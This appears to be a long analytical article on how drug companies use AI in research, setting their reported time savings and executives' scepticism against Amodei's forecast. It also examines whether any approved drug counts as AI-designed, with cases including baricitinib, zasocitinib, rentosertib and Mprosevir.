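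None of the reported statements addresses Amodei's original condition that someone first builds "powerful AI". Leiden was judging products that Vertex had already tried, and Boshoff was describing software that Pfizer uses today. They could be right about these and still be wrong about a much more capable system. Ricks's point about trials would apply even to such a system, because patients would still need time to respond to a drug. In fairness, Amodei had left the condition out of the video sentence that Ricks was answering.

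### What they had said before

The executives had spoken in favour of AI before November. In early June, Soriot said on the American television programme *Mad Money* that "the value of AI in our industry is productivity improvement," according to ventil.rs' *AstraZeneca CEO says AI is reshaping drug development*. He said AI can suggest new targets, improve a molecule and help remove features likely to cause side effects, and that it helps AstraZeneca decide which drugs to take further. Potter's *AstraZeneca CEO* (2026) presented his message as lower costs and better success rates in trials.

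This fits with what Soriot said in November. A company that designs drugs faster and drops the bad ones sooner is more productive, but it may still not know how to cure pancreatic cancer. His emphasis did change between June, when he was explaining to investors why AI was worth the money, and November, when he was responding to a claim about cures.

Ricks's position was also much the same in March, in the interview where he preferred narrow models to general ones. Fortune's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026) reports that he used the image of a toddler in the language of biology, which is similar to the blank page image from November. He was still willing to spend money on AI. In January, Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced that they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics.

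Yancopoulos had been harsher a year earlier. "AI cannot come up with a new idea," he said on a panel in November 2025, adding that it depends entirely on human genius, according to CEOInterviews' *George Yancopoulos on artificial intelligence*. None of the six came closer to saying that AI cannot do the job at all, and his claim looks too strong now that Anthropic's agents have found a new enzyme system mostly on their own. His complaint that medicine lacks the comprehensive data AI would need holds up better. To fix this, he wanted a national database of every American's health records, DNA and proteins, which he thought would "revolutionize science and biotechnology". So even he expected very rapid progress if someone collected the data.

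Novartis had said at the World Economic Forum in January that AI is not a magic wand and that many diseases still need long, rigorous trials (The Next Web, 2026). Amodei similarly wrote in his essay that intelligence is not "magic fairy dust". Later in the year, Narasimhan said the biggest challenge was still working out whether a target is the right one for a disease, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. Leiden shares this view but sounded far more hostile to AI.

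At that point Narasimhan thought AI could double the clinical success rate from 8% to 16%, whereas in November he hoped for 12%. He thought even gains of this size would be huge across the industry. The big drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, and by his count they have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years. Pfizer has a similar goal, which is to take twice as many promising drugs successfully through late-stage trials. Amodei's forecast requires biology to move about ten times as fast. The executives hope for closer to twice as many successful drugs. That would be the best thing to happen to their industry in decades, but most of today's incurable diseases would still be incurable in 2036.

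## What drug companies say AI does in their research

Drug companies expect far less of AI than Amodei does, but they say it already saves them a lot of time. Around 20 November 2026, Reuters published a survey of scientists at GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, AI has cut the time these companies need to produce new molecules and get them into human trials by as much as half. AstraZeneca's Sharon Barr said the company uses AI in every part of discovery and development. Aliza Apple, who runs a Lilly programme that gives smaller companies access to some of Lilly's AI models, responded to AI companies' talk of curing all disease by saying "it would be great for them to cure one" first.

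The industry had sounded less impressed in January. According to Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026), executives at large drugmakers and smaller biotech companies told Reuters that AI was saving weeks on paperwork and the search for trial participants, but had yet to find new molecules that lead to major medical advances. Both reports can be right, because a company that finds molecules twice as fast may still have no major advance until it learns, years later, whether they help patients.

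### Choosing targets

In *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery*, Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, describes how the company used AI to look for new drug targets in polycystic kidney disease. In this disease, the most common inherited kidney disease, cysts grow until the kidneys fail. The team built digital models of diseased kidney cells and simulated turning thousands of genes on and off to see which ones seemed to matter to the disease. It also used AI to search the scientific literature, human genetic data and the results of millions of experiments on single cells.

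This gave the team several dozen candidate genes. Researchers then tested them in organoids, tiny kidneys grown in a dish to mimic the disease. In under a year they had five targets they thought worth pursuing.

The team used AI to shorten the list of genes, then used laboratory work to decide which ones to keep. The shorter list was still very useful, since testing thousands of genes in organoids would take far longer than testing a few dozen. But the team learned nothing about the genes that the simulation ruled out, so it cannot know how many good targets it missed. The simulations also depend on laboratory work. Novartis is supplying kidney organoids, and experiments that disturb them, to a project that builds AI models of kidney disease at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre.

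Polycystic kidney disease is also a relatively favourable case, because biologists already know which faulty genes usually cause it. They therefore know roughly how to make a diseased cell in a dish or model one on a computer. Nobody can do this with the same confidence for Alzheimer's disease or depression. Even for the kidney disease, Novartis will need a Phase 2 trial to find out whether acting on any of the five targets helps patients.

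GSK also puts its best AI staff on the earliest stage of research, its chief executive, Luke Miels, told journalists in April. One of their jobs is to look for other diseases that a medicine might treat, including medicines GSK is thinking of buying, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*. This could be valuable because a drug that has been through some trials already has safety data.

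### Designing and improving molecules

Once a company has a target, its chemists have to balance 20 or 30 properties of a molecule at once, by Marshall's count. In Novartis's Huntington's disease project, the team wanted a "molecular glue" that would stick a protein to the cell's waste disposal system. Such molecules are hard to design for the brain, because they have to survive being swallowed and then get from the blood into the brain. The generative model proposed structures, and other models predicted properties such as how well each would enter the brain. Of the 15 million compounds Novartis designed, chemists made and tested the best 60 or so. Marshall writes that they would have made thousands without the models.

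The result was a promising basic structure that chemists are still improving, so it was not yet a drug candidate when Marshall described it.

AstraZeneca reports that its generative AI system, Reinvent, has halved the time needed to identify molecular structures that could become medicines. Reinvent is open source, so outsiders can check how it works, but not how much time it saves inside the company.

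Novo Nordisk says it used to need around eight design-make-test cycles of eight weeks each and now needs three cycles of four weeks each. That cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12, a fall of 81%. Fewer cycles alone would have cut it to 24 weeks, and shorter cycles alone would have cut it to 32. AI more naturally explains the drop in the number of cycles than the drop in their length, because better predictions leave chemists with fewer bad molecules to make. Robots or extra staff could also have shortened each cycle.

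The 12 weeks exclude most of the work of developing a drug: choosing the target, finding the first molecules that stick to it, the formal safety tests in animals, all the human trials and the regulator's review. The calculation also assumes that each cycle starts as soon as the last one ends. It is unclear how many projects have gone this fast, or whether the resulting molecules are any better than before. The year saved is 7% to 10% of the 10 to 15 years that the whole process usually takes.

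At Novartis, the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, Marshall told Reuters. The two companies' figures are broadly consistent. If Novartis had spent 64 weeks of its three years on design cycles and cut them to 12, it would now need 104 weeks, or two years, the upper end of its new range. The comparison is rough because the companies work on different diseases and may start counting at different points.

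Sanofi is more cautious. Matt Truppo, who leads its work on computation and AI in research, expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five, across more than 100 programmes. A project that would otherwise take three years would then take 27 to 29 months by late 2028 and perhaps 18 months by late 2031. Novartis says it is already at or close to 18 months. Truppo added that the same benefit may take some time to reach diseases outside those where Sanofi has the most data of its own. Sanofi does not give that data to AI companies to train their models.

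The general-purpose AI agents on which Amodei bases his forecast probably contributed little to most of these savings. Novo Nordisk announced in September that it would use Claude Science (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*), only two months before it gave Reuters its figures. In *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and acknowledges that it will have to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine. So the savings so far are weak evidence of how much or how little such agents could do.

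### Choosing which candidates to advance

Bristol Myers Squibb told Reuters that it would not have developed one of its drug candidates for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, without its AI systems. Robert Plenge, the chief research officer, said the company uses AI to refine new molecules and to run simulations, based on its trial data, that help it decide which ones should progress. He wants to connect these models to automated laboratories next, but others may have to do it. Jensen (2026) reported in *Bristol Myers research chief to depart in ‘evolution’ of company’s structure* that he is leaving in a reorganisation.

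If the claim is true, it matters more than saving a year, because without AI patients would never have had the chance of this drug. But it is very hard to check, since nobody ran the same project without AI. The drug may also fail. Reuters does not name it, but it could be BMS-986470, which makes cells destroy two proteins that hold back a healthy form of haemoglobin. BMS-986470 is a protein degrader, a class of drugs that the company's scientists were using AI to study by 2024, according to *Accelerating Targeted Protein Degradation Research with AI and Machine Learning* (Bence and Wang, 2024). UC San Diego's *A Study to Evaluate BMS-986470 in Healthy Volunteers* lists it in a combined Phase 1 and 2 trial, which is too early to know whether it works.

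Simulations based on past trials lack data on molecules that nobody thought good enough to test in people. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because when a company drops a molecule because of a model's prediction, it never finds out whether the molecule would have worked. If a model wrongly rejected one good drug in five, the company might see only a smaller and apparently better set of candidates.

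Novartis has collected more than 30 years of its laboratory and clinical studies in one database. Marshall considers the dull work of cleaning and standardising the data one of the biggest reasons AI became useful. Novartis scientists used AI to build activity profiles of heart muscle cells that predict whether a compound will harm the heart in people. When they applied these profiles to compounds from a preclinical programme, some otherwise promising ones looked dangerous. Laboratory tests confirmed the prediction, so chemists can now avoid similar compounds.

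Animal tests miss so many side effects that a model like this can be worth using even if it isn't very accurate. How much it helps depends on how often it misses real dangers and how often it predicts false ones, but Marshall gives neither rate.

### Setting doses

Sanofi told Reuters that an "AI-enabled approach" let it skip a dose-selection study for the asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. A good drug can fail in trials if the dose is too low to work or high enough to harm patients.

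The company's scientists had described a model of asthma that they used to speed up the drug's development in 2024. It represents how immune cells and the signals between them stimulate one another, and how the cells move between places such as the lymph nodes and the lungs. Siokis, Wagenhuber and colleagues write in *In-silico clinical trials in virtual asthma patients powered by QSP* that they tuned the model using laboratory data and the results of Phase 2 trials of five other drugs, then checked it against Phase 3 trials of four of those drugs. They varied the numbers in the model, such as how fast the body makes a certain protein, to produce virtual patients who differ from each other roughly as real ones do.

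To simulate lunsekimig, the scientists added information to their model about how tightly the drug binds to its two targets and how the body should absorb and clear it. They tested the model by predicting the results of a small trial in which asthma patients received a single dose, without using any data from that trial. The predictions matched the results well, according to Sanofi's *Digital “Twinning”* (2024). This was a fairly good test because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the results.

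Sanofi then used the model to choose the doses for the next trial and went straight to Phase 2b, the later and larger part of Phase 2. The FDA accepted the plan, according to a presentation by the head of the modelling team (Wagenhuber, 2024, *Applications of Virtual Patients in Pharmaceutical Development*).

The model helped the company decide which doses to test, but it did not choose the final dose, although "skipping a dose-selection study" makes it sound as if it did. The trial registry entry on Veeva describes the 685-patient Phase 2b trial as a dose-ranging study, meaning that it compared several doses. Researchers were still using the results to choose a single dose for Phase 3 in September 2026, according to HCPLive's *AIRCULES*.

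In that trial, lunsekimig reduced asthma flare-ups by about 39% overall and by 55% at the highest dose. The model had also predicted that lunsekimig would be the most effective asthma drug, ahead of two others in a simulation with 1,000 virtual patients. Sanofi's trial compared the drug with a placebo, so it did not test that prediction. Before the results came out, the company's research chief, Houman Ashrafian, had noted that newer asthma drugs increasingly have similar effects on flare-ups, according to BioPharma Dive. That makes it seem less likely that lunsekimig is clearly better than the other drugs.

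Sanofi (2026) announced in April that the drug also succeeded against nasal polyps but failed its main test in eczema. The scientists built their model for asthma, so the eczema failure does not count against it.

Many people would hesitate to call this method AI. Wagenhuber describes the model as a set of ordinary differential equations, the kind of mathematics engineers use to predict how a bridge will sway. Scientists built it from what they already knew about asthma, whereas AlphaFold learned protein shapes from data. One of the most concrete savings in the Reuters survey may therefore reflect good mathematical modelling more than recent progress in AI.

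The method also needs a disease that scientists already understand fairly well. Sanofi acknowledges that virtual patients work best for diseases caused by a single faulty gene and with well-understood biology, and that their use in cancer is much more limited. For asthma, the modellers could draw on trials of several earlier drugs. Anyone developing the first effective treatment for a disease would have no such trials, and most of the diseases in Amodei's forecast need much better treatments than they have now.

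### Finding trial patients

In October 2026 AstraZeneca and the software company Oracle agreed to use AI to find people for trials sooner. According to *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients* (Stan, 2026), Oracle will supply software and hospital data with patients' names removed. The system should help doctors spot people who might suit a study. The doctors will still treat these patients and sign them up, and AstraZeneca will not see who the patients are. In January Oracle had announced a similar platform that draws on millions of patient records with names removed, each following a patient over time (Oracle, 2026).

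The first programme, in Abu Dhabi, is for people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and it had no results to report in October. The agreement is not binding, and the companies say it is meant to test "practical ways" to connect research with care, as quoted in pharmaphorum's *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026).

Slow recruitment is a problem, so using AI to speed it up could help a good deal. If a company needs a year to find enough patients for a trial and treats each of them for a year, the trial takes two years from the first patient's first dose to the last patient's final visit. If AI halved the recruitment time, the trial would take 18 months, a quarter less, but even instant recruitment could not bring it below a year.

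AstraZeneca also uses AI to identify the patients most likely to benefit from a drug. In a Phase 3 trial of the lung cancer drug Datroway, software uses digital images of tumour tissue to measure how much of the drug's target is on the surface of the cells and how much is inside them. Selecting patients this way could raise the clinical success rate more than recruiting them faster, because a drug that helps only some patients can appear ineffective in a trial that includes everyone. However, regulators might then approve the drug only for patients who meet the same criteria.

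Other companies use AI to plan the trial itself. Bristol Myers Squibb has a deal with Faro to help design and draft trials, and expects its efforts in this area to cut cycle times by 30% compared with a few years ago. Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca and the Japanese drugmaker Astellas also share operating data from their trials with Evinova, whose software uses it to give each company benchmarks and recommendations. The pooled data could one day help show whether AI makes trials faster, if the comparison were published.

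### Writing and summarising documents

Pfizer uses AI to draft documents and summarise its safety reports. The summaries are faster to read, but somebody still has to check that they have not left out an important report, since a rare side effect may first appear in only a handful of patients.

This may be the most believable use of AI in the industry, because language models are good at drafting and summarising, and staff can compare the result with the original. It also saves the least time. The January report described savings of weeks, including the time saved in recruiting patients. A regulator's review takes more than a year on average, and submitting a file three weeks early will probably bring the decision forward by about the same amount.

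### How strong the evidence is

The table lists the main savings that companies have put a number on.

| Company | Work affected | Saving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate | Three years cut to 18 to 24 months | Reported average |
| Novo Nordisk | Design-make-test cycles | 64 weeks cut to 12 | Reported |
| AstraZeneca | Identifying molecular structures | Half the time | Reported |
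| Sanofi | Development of lunsekimig | At least a year | Reported for one drug |
| Sanofi | Early discovery, over 100 programmes | 20% to 25% in two years, perhaps half in five | Forecast |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Choosing targets and designing molecules | Half the time | Target |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Clinical trial operations | 30% shorter cycles | Expected |
| AstraZeneca | Working out how to manufacture a drug | Half the time | Hope |

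Half of these savings have not happened yet. The companies reported the other half themselves, choosing what to include, and had no comparison group of similar projects without AI. Other claims include no numbers. In BioSpace's *How AI is now essential in biopharma*, Pam Cheng of AstraZeneca said AI was bringing "measurable efficiencies" but did not say what the company had measured.

A correct average can still mislead. A company that adopted new tools at the start of 2024 might calculate its average in November 2026 using only projects that had started since the adoption and already produced a drug candidate. All of them would have taken less than three years, because slower projects would not have finished. The average would look better than the old one even if the tools had made no difference. Novartis may well have allowed for this, but the Reuters survey does not include the number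 of projects or the years its figures cover.

Even so, much of the saving is probably real. Competing companies that use different systems report broadly similar gains in the same part of the work. The explanation also makes sense, since a chemist who makes 60 compounds should finish sooner than one who makes thousands.

Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured the savings in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen, which found that AI cut preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). That figure is the best case, and it reflects the opinions of people who work in the industry. TD Cowen analyst Brendan Smith had said in January that investors might need another one to three years to judge how much AI speeds up drug development,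 because the savings depend on how and where companies use the tools (GxP News, 2026).

Outside forecasts cannot replace measurements either. In September 2025, 11 experts from contract research firms, biotech companies and brokerages told Reuters that AI and less animal testing could together cut timelines and costs by at least half within three to five years (*AI-driven drug discovery picks up as FDA pushes to reduce animal testing*, 2025). Their forecast cannot be judged before September 2028. A company could provide a better test with fairly little work by publishing the start date of every project since, say, 2015, and the date on which the project produced a drug candidate or the company gave up on it.

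Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor in training at the University of Chicago, has helped count the AI-enabled drug candidates in human trials. Their number grew by only about a tenth in the eight months to March 2026, but he expects it to rise sharply over the next one to three years. He told Reuters that he doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and doubts they will win approval any faster.

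If the reported savings are accurate, AI cuts a year to 18 months from discovery at Novartis, and at least another year for a drug like lunsekimig. A company that achieved both could shorten a 12-year project to about nine and a half years. Faster discovery might matter more because it lets the same scientists produce more candidates, or "more shots on goal", as Smith put it to Axios. A team that cut its time per candidate from three years to 18 months could send twice as many into trials. If one in ten still succeeded, the company would get twice as many new drugs, but it would also have to pay for twice as many trials and find patients for them.

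## What counts as an AI-designed drug, and whether one has been approved

Drug companies report faster discovery, but it has not yet led to a new American medicine that everyone agrees AI designed. Critics of the technology leaders often point this out, though their claims differ. According to 金融界, no drug designed *entirely* by AI has won FDA approval. That statement follows Leiden's remarks in the article but is not a quotation from him, so the wording may be the Wall Street Journal's or the site's own.

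An opinion article in MedCity News says that no AI-designed drug has FDA approval, without the qualifier "entirely". *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, makes the broader claim that no drug "discovered or designed" by AI has full approval. Transformer says that no AI-discovered drug has reached the market, "at least not one that's been labelled as such", and does not mention the FDA.

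Some of these claims are true and others are doubtful. A company would struggle to design a drug entirely by AI, because every design-make-test cycle still depends on laboratory work. "Discovered" is looser than "designed" and could include finding a new use for a drug already on sale. A claim about "the market" covers China as well as the United States.

### Five things AI might have done

People might call K-12, the invented kidney drug, an AI drug for any of these reasons:

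- AI chose the target. Software noticed that an overactive enzyme drives the scarring, and chemists then found K-12 by ordinary methods.
- AI generated the molecule. Biologists already wanted to block the enzyme, and a generative model proposed K-12, which nobody had made before.
- AI chose the molecule from a set. K-12 was one of a million compounds in an existing collection, and a model picked it out.
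- AI found a new use for an old drug. K-12 was already an arthritis pill, and software suggested trying it on kidneys.
- AI only helped. A model predicted the best dose or warned of a liver problem, but people chose both the target and the molecule.

A drug is usually called AI-designed if machine learning mainly generated or chose its molecule. This definition excludes a conventional molecule with an AI-chosen target and an old drug with a new use. "Mainly" is open to dispute, since every project mixes software with laboratory work. The looser term "AI-discovered" has no agreed threshold either, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which follows such drugs through human trials.

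If Leiden is right about targets, a drug could meet the definition and still be weak evidence for Amodei's forecast, because AI may only have designed a better molecule for an already known target.

### Two COVID-19 treatments

The FDA has approved at least one treatment that began with an AI search. In early 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might work against the new coronavirus. Their software used a large network of known links between drugs, proteins and diseases. It led them to AAK1, a protein that helps viruses get into cells, and then to approved drugs that block it. Several of these seemed too toxic at the doses patients would need, but baricitinib, which Eli Lilly already sold as a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, seemed tolerable and also reduces inflammation. The researchers published the idea in *The Lancet* that February.

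In Lilly's main trial, COV-BARRIER, doctors randomly assigned 1,525 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 to baricitinib or a placebo on top of usual care. The drug did not clearly reduce the share of patients who got worse, which was the trial's main measure. But 8% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% of those on the placebo. Other large trials also found a benefit. In May 2022, the FDA approved the drug for some hospitalised adults with COVID-19.

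Just over two years from suggestion to approval is extremely fast. Much of the speed came from the pandemic, which created urgency and many patients to study, and from using an existing drug, which meant nobody had to invent a molecule or establish its safety in people from scratch.

AI found this use for baricitinib, but chemists at the American company Incyte had designed the drug years earlier. Doctors might well have tried it anyway, because they were already testing other drugs that calm the immune system, and its benefit probably comes mostly from that effect. Whether baricitinib counts as an AI discovery also depends on the disease, because BenevolentAI had no part in some of its approved uses. In September 2026, for example, the FDA approved it for adolescents with a severe form of patchy hair loss, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026).

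Recursion, an American company that uses AI to find drugs, hopes to do something similar with REC-4881. AI had identified the drug's mechanism as promising for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps form in the bowel, and Recursion then licensed the drug from the Japanese company Takeda. In an early trial that is still running, the median patient's polyp burden fell by 43% over three months, PharmaVoice reported in July 2026. REC-4881 has never been on sale, so approval would give patients a new medicine. Someone could fairly call the drug AI-discovered, though AI had no part in designing the molecule.

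The FDA also authorised a COVID-19 antibody from Lilly and the Canadian company AbCellera in early 2022. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites it as a tangible example of how AI can help in drug discovery. AI did not generate the antibody, which came from the blood of a recovered patient, but software helped the researchers sort through a large number of natural antibodies. The FDA's decision was an emergency authorisation, which is temporary and requires less evidence than an approval, though Fortune calls it an "emergency FDA approval". The FDA ended the authorisation in November 2022, when new variants of the virus had become resistant.

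### Zasocitinib and physics-based design

The FDA's decision on zasocitinib is the one most likely to reopen the argument. Zasocitinib is a once-daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches of skin. The biotech company Nimbus discovered the drug with Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, and sold it to Takeda in 2023 for $4 billion up front.

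The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. AI did not choose this target, which geneticists had already linked to immune diseases. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold another TYK2 blocker, Sotyktu, since 2022. The difficult part for chemists was finding a molecule that sticks tightly to TYK2 but hardly at all to its close relatives, which do other jobs in the body. Blocking them can cause side effects.

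Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In a physics-based simulation, a computer models the protein and a possible drug atom by atom and uses the laws of physics to calculate how strongly they attract each other. A chemist can change one part of the drug molecule and run the calculation again to see whether the attraction is stronger. Machine learning finds patterns in earlier results. The two methods work well together because the physics calculations are slow. A team can run them on a few thousand molecules, train a machine-learning model on the results, and use it to estimate the results for millions more.

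Whether this makes zasocitinib an AI-designed drug depends on how much machine learning contributed to its design, which is very hard to judge from outside. Chemists were simulating molecules long before anyone called it AI, and Sanofi's virtual asthma patients raise the same problem. Zasocitinib easily qualifies if all sophisticated software counts as AI, but so do many drugs that have been on sale for years. It probably does not qualify, or is at best a borderline case, if the molecule has to come mainly from machine learning.

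There is much less doubt that the drug works. In a Phase 2b trial with 259 patients, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses improved by at least 75% on a standard psoriasis score within 12 weeks, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. Takeda then ran Phase 3 trials with nearly 3,000 patients in all, and announced in December 2025 that the two trials comparing zasocitinib with a placebo had met their main goals.

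Another Phase 3 trial, LATITUDE Atlas, compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu in people with moderate to severe psoriasis. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% of those on Sotyktu, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* by Stein Gold (2026), the dermatologist who led the trial. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives 35% and 14%. By either set of figures, about five patients would need to take zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu for one more to have clear skin at 16 weeks. Patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well.

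Stein Gold attributes the gap partly to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2. If that is right, the simulations may have contributed, since the chemists needed them to make the drug selective. But zasocitinib also came later, and a team that designs the second drug for a target can learn from the first. The trial shows that Nimbus found a better molecule, but it doesn't rule out that ordinary chemistry could have found it too.

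As of early December 2026, the FDA had not approved zasocitinib. It has given the drug a priority review, which is faster than a standard review, and should decide in mid-March 2027.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib fits the label much better, because AI contributed both its target and its molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs.

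Insilico's software first connected a protein called TNIK to both scarring and inflammation, using an approach that drew on research into ageing. Generative models then proposed molecules that would block TNIK and have the other properties a medicine needs. Chemists elsewhere had already made TNIK blockers as possible cancer drugs, so the software mainly added the link between the protein and lung scarring.

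Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that rentosertib's target and design were "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence", but an earlier PharmaVoice article quotes the company calling the drug the "first end-to-end generative AI-assisted drug". "Assisted" is more accurate because people still had to make the molecules, test them in cells and animals, and decide which one to take into trials.

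The best evidence so far comes from a Phase 2a trial in China, which Insilico's team published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with side effects was broadly similar across the groups. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo.

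Any improvement is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. In a group of 18, one patient gaining an extra 500 millilitres would raise the average by about 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug slows a disease that kills over several years.

Insilico's Phase 3 trial should be a much better test. According to IntuitionLabs, the company plans to enrol 320 patients in China, more than four times as many as in Phase 2a. It will follow them for 52 weeks instead of 12. The first patient was dosed on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. Since the trial is in China, the Chinese regulator might well approve the drug before the FDA does.

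IntuitionLabs calls rentosertib the furthest-advanced AI-discovered drug, whereas AIAIAI.FYI considers zasocitinib the closest to approval. Zasocitinib is years ahead of rentosertib, so the two sources disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered. Some drugs with a clearer AI origin than zasocitinib also reached Phase 3 before rentosertib. For example, the American company Generate:Biomedicines started a Phase 3 trial of its AI-engineered antibody GB-0895 in December 2025.

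### Approvals outside the United States

China has approved a drug that its developers credit partly to AI. On 2 September 2026, Westlake University in Hangzhou announced that the national regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19, according to People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026). Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug while it collects more evidence.

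Mprosevir blocks a protein that the coronavirus uses to cut out the parts it needs to copy itself. This protein was already a popular target. To find a molecule that blocks it, the Westlake team used a pool of 49 billion compounds, each identified by its own strip of DNA. They dipped the protein into the pool, pulled it out and read the DNA strips of the compounds that had stuck to it.

This left more than 100 promising compounds. Making and testing all of them would have taken a lot of work, so the team built an AI model for this protein and used it to choose nine. Six of the nine strongly blocked the protein, and after further checks the team settled on one, WLU6937. They then spent two years trying to improve on it, retraining their models on new laboratory results, and concluded that WLU6937 was still the best molecule. They had chosen it only six months after first copying the protein,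 according to Tide News' *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026).

Most of the narrowing happened before the AI model was used. The barcode method eliminated all but about one in 500 million compounds in the pool, and the model then eliminated about ten in eleven of the 100 that remained. It is also impossible to know how well the model chose without testing the compounds it rejected. Six hits out of nine is impressive if only ten of the 100 would have worked, but if 60 would have, the team could have expected five or six hits by picking nine at random.

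AI also helped the team set up the screening, so it made a real contribution. But machine learning did not generate the molecule and was only one of several steps in choosing it. "AI-assisted", the label that the Chinese press uses, seems about right. Huang Jing, one of the scientists behind the drug, said that AI clearly makes research cheaper and more efficient but has not yet truly transformed drug development as a whole (Liu, 2026, *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*).

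People's Daily reports that the drug took three and a half years to get from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials, which excludes the regulator's review and any other delay before approval. The team formed in March 2020, so the whole project took more than six years. That is still well below the usual 10 to 15 years, but COVID-19 drugs are unusually quick to test because patients fall ill suddenly and most recover within weeks.

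MDR-001, a weight-loss pill from the Hangzhou company MindRank, could become a stronger Chinese example. It acts on the same target as the popular injections. According to *从10年到4.5年 “钱塘造”创新药 怎么把研发时间砍掉一半多？* (杨, 2026), the company used AI to design the molecule and needed to make only 80 compounds in eight months to get a drug candidate. In a Phase 2b trial with 317 people, participants lost an average of 10.3% of their weight in 24 weeks, and 0.8% stopped because of side effects. MindRank began Phase 3 in January 2026, has recruited 760 people, and hopes to start selling the drug in late 2028 or early 2029.

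If the company keeps to that schedule, China could approve an AI-generated molecule before rentosertib is approved. That approval would be good evidence that AI can design useful drugs quickly, but not that AI can find out how to treat a disease, since researchers understood this target long before MindRank existed.

### Candidates that failed

Several drugs credited to AI have already failed in human trials. One of the best known is REC-994, which Recursion tested against cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that he found the drug as a doctoral student. He ran a screen in which software analysed images of cells to identify promising compounds, and Recursion later licensed the work from his university.

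In a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients, REC-994 appeared safe, and after a year brain scans suggested that the higher dose might be shrinking the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Recursion had recently merged with Exscientia, another AI drug company, and shelved three candidates that month partly to save money, according to Fortune.

After its success with baricitinib, BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293, an eczema cream whose target its software had helped choose. The company announced in April 2023 that the cream was safe in a Phase 2a trial with 91 patients but reduced itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. When a drug is safe but has no benefit, its target was usually wrong. Verge Genomics also used AI to find VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early-stage trial.

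The same definition of an AI drug should apply to failures and successes. Gibson used open-source image-analysis software for REC-994, and the molecule was an existing compound. Anyone who thinks zasocitinib involved too little machine learning to count as an AI drug should probably not count REC-994 as an AI failure either. BEN-2293 is a fairer example of an AI failure because its developer's software helped pick the target, and the trial result calls that choice into question.

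### Which versions of the claim are true

The table sets out what AI did for each drug.

| Drug | AI chose the target | AI generated the molecule | AI chose it from a set | AI found a new use | AI only helped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | FDA approval since 2022 |
| Lilly and AbCellera's antibody | No | No | No | No | Yes | FDA emergency authorisation, now ended |
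| Zasocitinib | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Phase 3 in China |
| Mprosevir | No | No | Partly | No | Arguably | Conditional approval in China |
| MDR-001 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Phase 3 in China |
| REC-4881 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Early trial still running |
| REC-994 | No | No | Yes, if the image software counts | No | Arguably | Dropped in 2025 |
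| BEN-2293 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Failed in Phase 2a |

The drugmakers' claim is correct. As of early December 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug whose molecule was mainly generated or chosen by machine learning. The stricter version, that no approved drug was designed *entirely* by AI, is also correct but not very informative, because it would probably still be true if AI had done 90% of the work on a dozen approved drugs.

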